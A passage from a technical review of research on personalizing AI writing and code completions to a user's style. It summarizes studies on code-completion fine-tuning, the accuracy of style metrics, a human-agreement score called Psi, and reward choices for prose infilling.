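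Editing moved the drafts about 0.55 standard deviations closer to the participants' own writing, but the edited drafts were still 1.43 standard deviations closer to the model's style than to the participants'. Yet the participants rated the edited drafts as no less representative of their style than what they had written alone. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.24 with the embedding scores, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

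Writers may overlook traces of the model's style, or the embeddings may pick up patterns that writers don't care about. The comparison may also exaggerate the remaining distance, because participants wrote their unassisted texts for different tasks, and one person's wedding vows and apology letter would differ in style even without AI.

### Completions in a programmer's conventions

Researchers have mostly personalized code completions by training models on a developer's or an organization's earlier work. In *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025) did this for 136 developers on open-source projects at Apache and Spring. They hid parts of Java methods that each developer had written, trained models on the older changes and tested them on the newest.

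Training a small T5 model on the organization's code significantly increased exact matches for 64% of the developers and reduced them for one. In a test with Code Llama 7B on 20 developers, 55% had significant gains and none had losses. Training on a developer's own code helped less, which Giagnorio and colleagues attribute to how little of it there was.

The exact-match rate reflects both style and knowledge of the project. For one Apache developer, it rose from 26.4% to 39.2% after training on the developer's own code, and to 83.4% after training on the organization's code. Naming and formatting habits seem unlikely to explain such a large increase, which probably comes from repeated project code. A completion that follows every convention but solves the problem differently also counts as a miss. GitHub's reward for code that matches a project's style has a similar aim to organization-wide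 training, since both favor shared conventions over an individual's preferences.

An alternative is to put information about the developer in the input. *Deep Learning-based Code Completion* (2025) adds statements from the developer's recent commits that resemble the current method, and the functions they call most often. GitHub is adding stated preferences to its Copilot model. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, these will include how often the model makes suggestions and how large its edits are. Like Windsurf's setting, these preferences are general and don't apply to just one gap.

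### How well the style measures work

*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested the measures themselves. In 636 cases, it used each measure to pick which of two texts was closer in style to a reference text. The table shows the accuracy of one measure of each type. Guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Different kinds of text | Same kind, different authors | AI text with or without a style sample |
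|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words (BLEU) | 86.9% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| Style embeddings (StyleDistance) | 92.6% | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 96.1% | 80.7% | 67.8% |

The last column is the most relevant to infilling, because both texts answer the same request. All three measures did worst there, and GPT-4.1's lead over the shared-words measure could be due to chance. Some of the errors may not be real, because the answer counted as right assumes that a model given a style sample wrote more like the author.

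Short texts made the task harder. When the references were Reddit posts averaging 38 words, even a combination of measures was right only 53.6% of the time. A one-sentence infill contains even less evidence of style than those posts. People also found style difficult, with an agreement rate of 0.64, compared with 0.78 for content.

A larger study by Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, covers 32 measures and ten languages. Models rewrote texts in the style of a sample, and three people rated each result. To compare the measures, Jangra and de Wynter trained a small model to predict the human ratings from each one, then computed

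$$\Psi = \frac{E_0 - E_m}{E_0 - E_H}.$$

Here $E_m$ is the average error of the prediction, $E_0$ the error from always guessing the average rating, and $E_H$ the error of one human rater in predicting the others. A measure that predicts no better than guessing the average scores 0, and one as good as a human rater scores 1. For example, if the three errors are 0.7, 1.0 and 0.4 points, the measure scores 0.5.

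The best single measures of style were simple comparisons of wording or meaning, which scored 0.43 and did better than any judge model. All the measures combined scored 0.78. A more capable judge wasn't necessarily better. Before this adjustment, GPT-5.5's style ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with people's, compared with 0.39 for the much smaller Gemma 4 12B. Combining measures is therefore the most promising approach, but it requires human ratings in each language to learn from.

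The study also scored leakage, which is content the model copies from the style sample into the new text. Judge models detected it well, with correlations up to 0.76. Checking for leakage would be useful in personalized infills, where a detail from an old letter could end up in a new one.

### Preference training for prose infills

No study appears to have trained a prose infilling model on human preferences about length and style. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no such study and no test of infills in a tone the user had requested. One search covered preference training on prose infilling since June 2024, and the other covered prose infilling with control over length and style since 2025. Neither included news or the wider web, so companies may have done such work without publishing a paper.

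The closest result was *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025), which applies GRPO to complete stories. Its prompts ask for 1,200 to 1,500 words that imitate features of a sample, such as its cadence, sentence length and dialogue. A story that long provides plenty of text for computing a reward, and it doesn't have to join a suffix.

Choosing a reward would be harder for infills. Training on embedding scores would push a model to remove traces of its own style that writers may not notice or mind, while training on writers' approval would leave those traces in. An outside rater could judge whether an infill fits the passage, but would need samples of the writer's work to judge whether it sounds like the writer.
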